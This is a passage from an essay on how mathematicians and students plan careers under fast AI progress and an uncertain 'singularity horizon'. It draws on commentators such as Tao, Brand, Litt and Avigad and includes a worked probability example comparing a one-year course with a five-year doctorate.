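Some of this may already be happening in mathematics. Terence Tao knows as much as anyone about both the subject and its use of AI, yet he called the situation "a very confusing mess" in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*). His remark doesn't measure anybody's horizon, however, and he may simply have been more candid than others.

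The futurist David Wood sets a stricter standard, writing in Transpolitica that "the Singularity" in its full sense means the disruption of all areas of life at once. By that definition, someone whose household chores haven't changed is not living through one. But even a change that affects every part of life could reach different people at different times, as the spread of industry did, so the definition doesn't show that everybody would go through a singularity together.

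### Planning with a short horizon

The prospect of a singularity can affect how people plan. Stewart Brand co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) complained that people had begun to speak of the near future in months and the distant future in years, and to treat anything decades away as unknowable. As a result, he thought, haste had come to look like a virtue. He feared that only people near the leading edge of technology would still understand the world, and he wanted others to give early warning and start building correctives. He offered no figures to show that plans had become shorter.

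Examples are now easy to find, though people are reacting to existing results as well as to what may come. In February, Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) included a letter from a young would-be scientist who no longer knew which decisions to make. Aaronson has no idea what careers to suggest to his graduate students. The mathematician Ken Ono worked with Naskręcki on the 2025 test and later joined an AI company. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he told an audience at Berkeley that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience's anger.

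In 1998 Sandberg warned that calling the future unpredictable made many people feel helpless. A horizon whose distance people can roughly estimate leaves them more room for choice. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make her training useless for earning a living. A one-year course then has an 80% chance of still being useful when she finishes it, and a five-year doctorate only 33%. If the doctorate would be worth twice as much as the course, the course is the better bet. If she puts the yearly chance at 5%, the figures are 95% and 77%, and the doctorate is clearly better. She may also want the doctorate for its own sake, but she can weigh that against the odds, which she couldn't do if she believed the future was unknowable.

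The calculation also shows where step 4 goes too far. She plans according to her estimate, but the outcome depends on the true chance. A change can affect her even if she hasn't noticed it, and Goldberg's problems were within reach of a machine whether or not she believed it. It therefore helps to draw on other people's horizons, particularly those of people who have been right before. In March, well before most of the year's famous proofs, the logician Jeremy Avigad was urging his colleagues to keep up with the technology and prepare for disruption (Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*).

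People can also plan for a period they cannot foresee by working through scenarios. At an August meeting at OpenAI, Litt described a future in which mathematics stalls even though AI is far better at it than people. He stressed in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that this was not a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he wrote that he found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but expected that it would, and he set out how the profession's institutions might adapt.

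The personal reading overlooks risks that people share. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, admits that he fears for his job, but he complains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that his colleagues often confuse such fears with the question of what mathematical research is for. Mathematicians also share many of their worries with everyone else, including, according to Coda Story, lost jobs, the unpaid use of people's work and students who no longer learn properly. If AI became dangerous to all of humanity, no change in one person's plans or sense of self would be an adequate response. Chislenko did not think it would be, since he went on to call for research into tools to help bring about a good future.

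Sensible personal decisions can even make a shared problem worse. A student who leaves mathematics because she cannot see two years ahead may be choosing well for herself. But Goldberg fears that the field will have no room for the young people who would have led it in 20 years, and thinks the world will still need them. If most students leave, the field will lose these future leaders even if AI never makes mathematicians unnecessary. No single student can prevent this by staying, but universities and funders could by paying for positions that last longer than anyone can see ahead.
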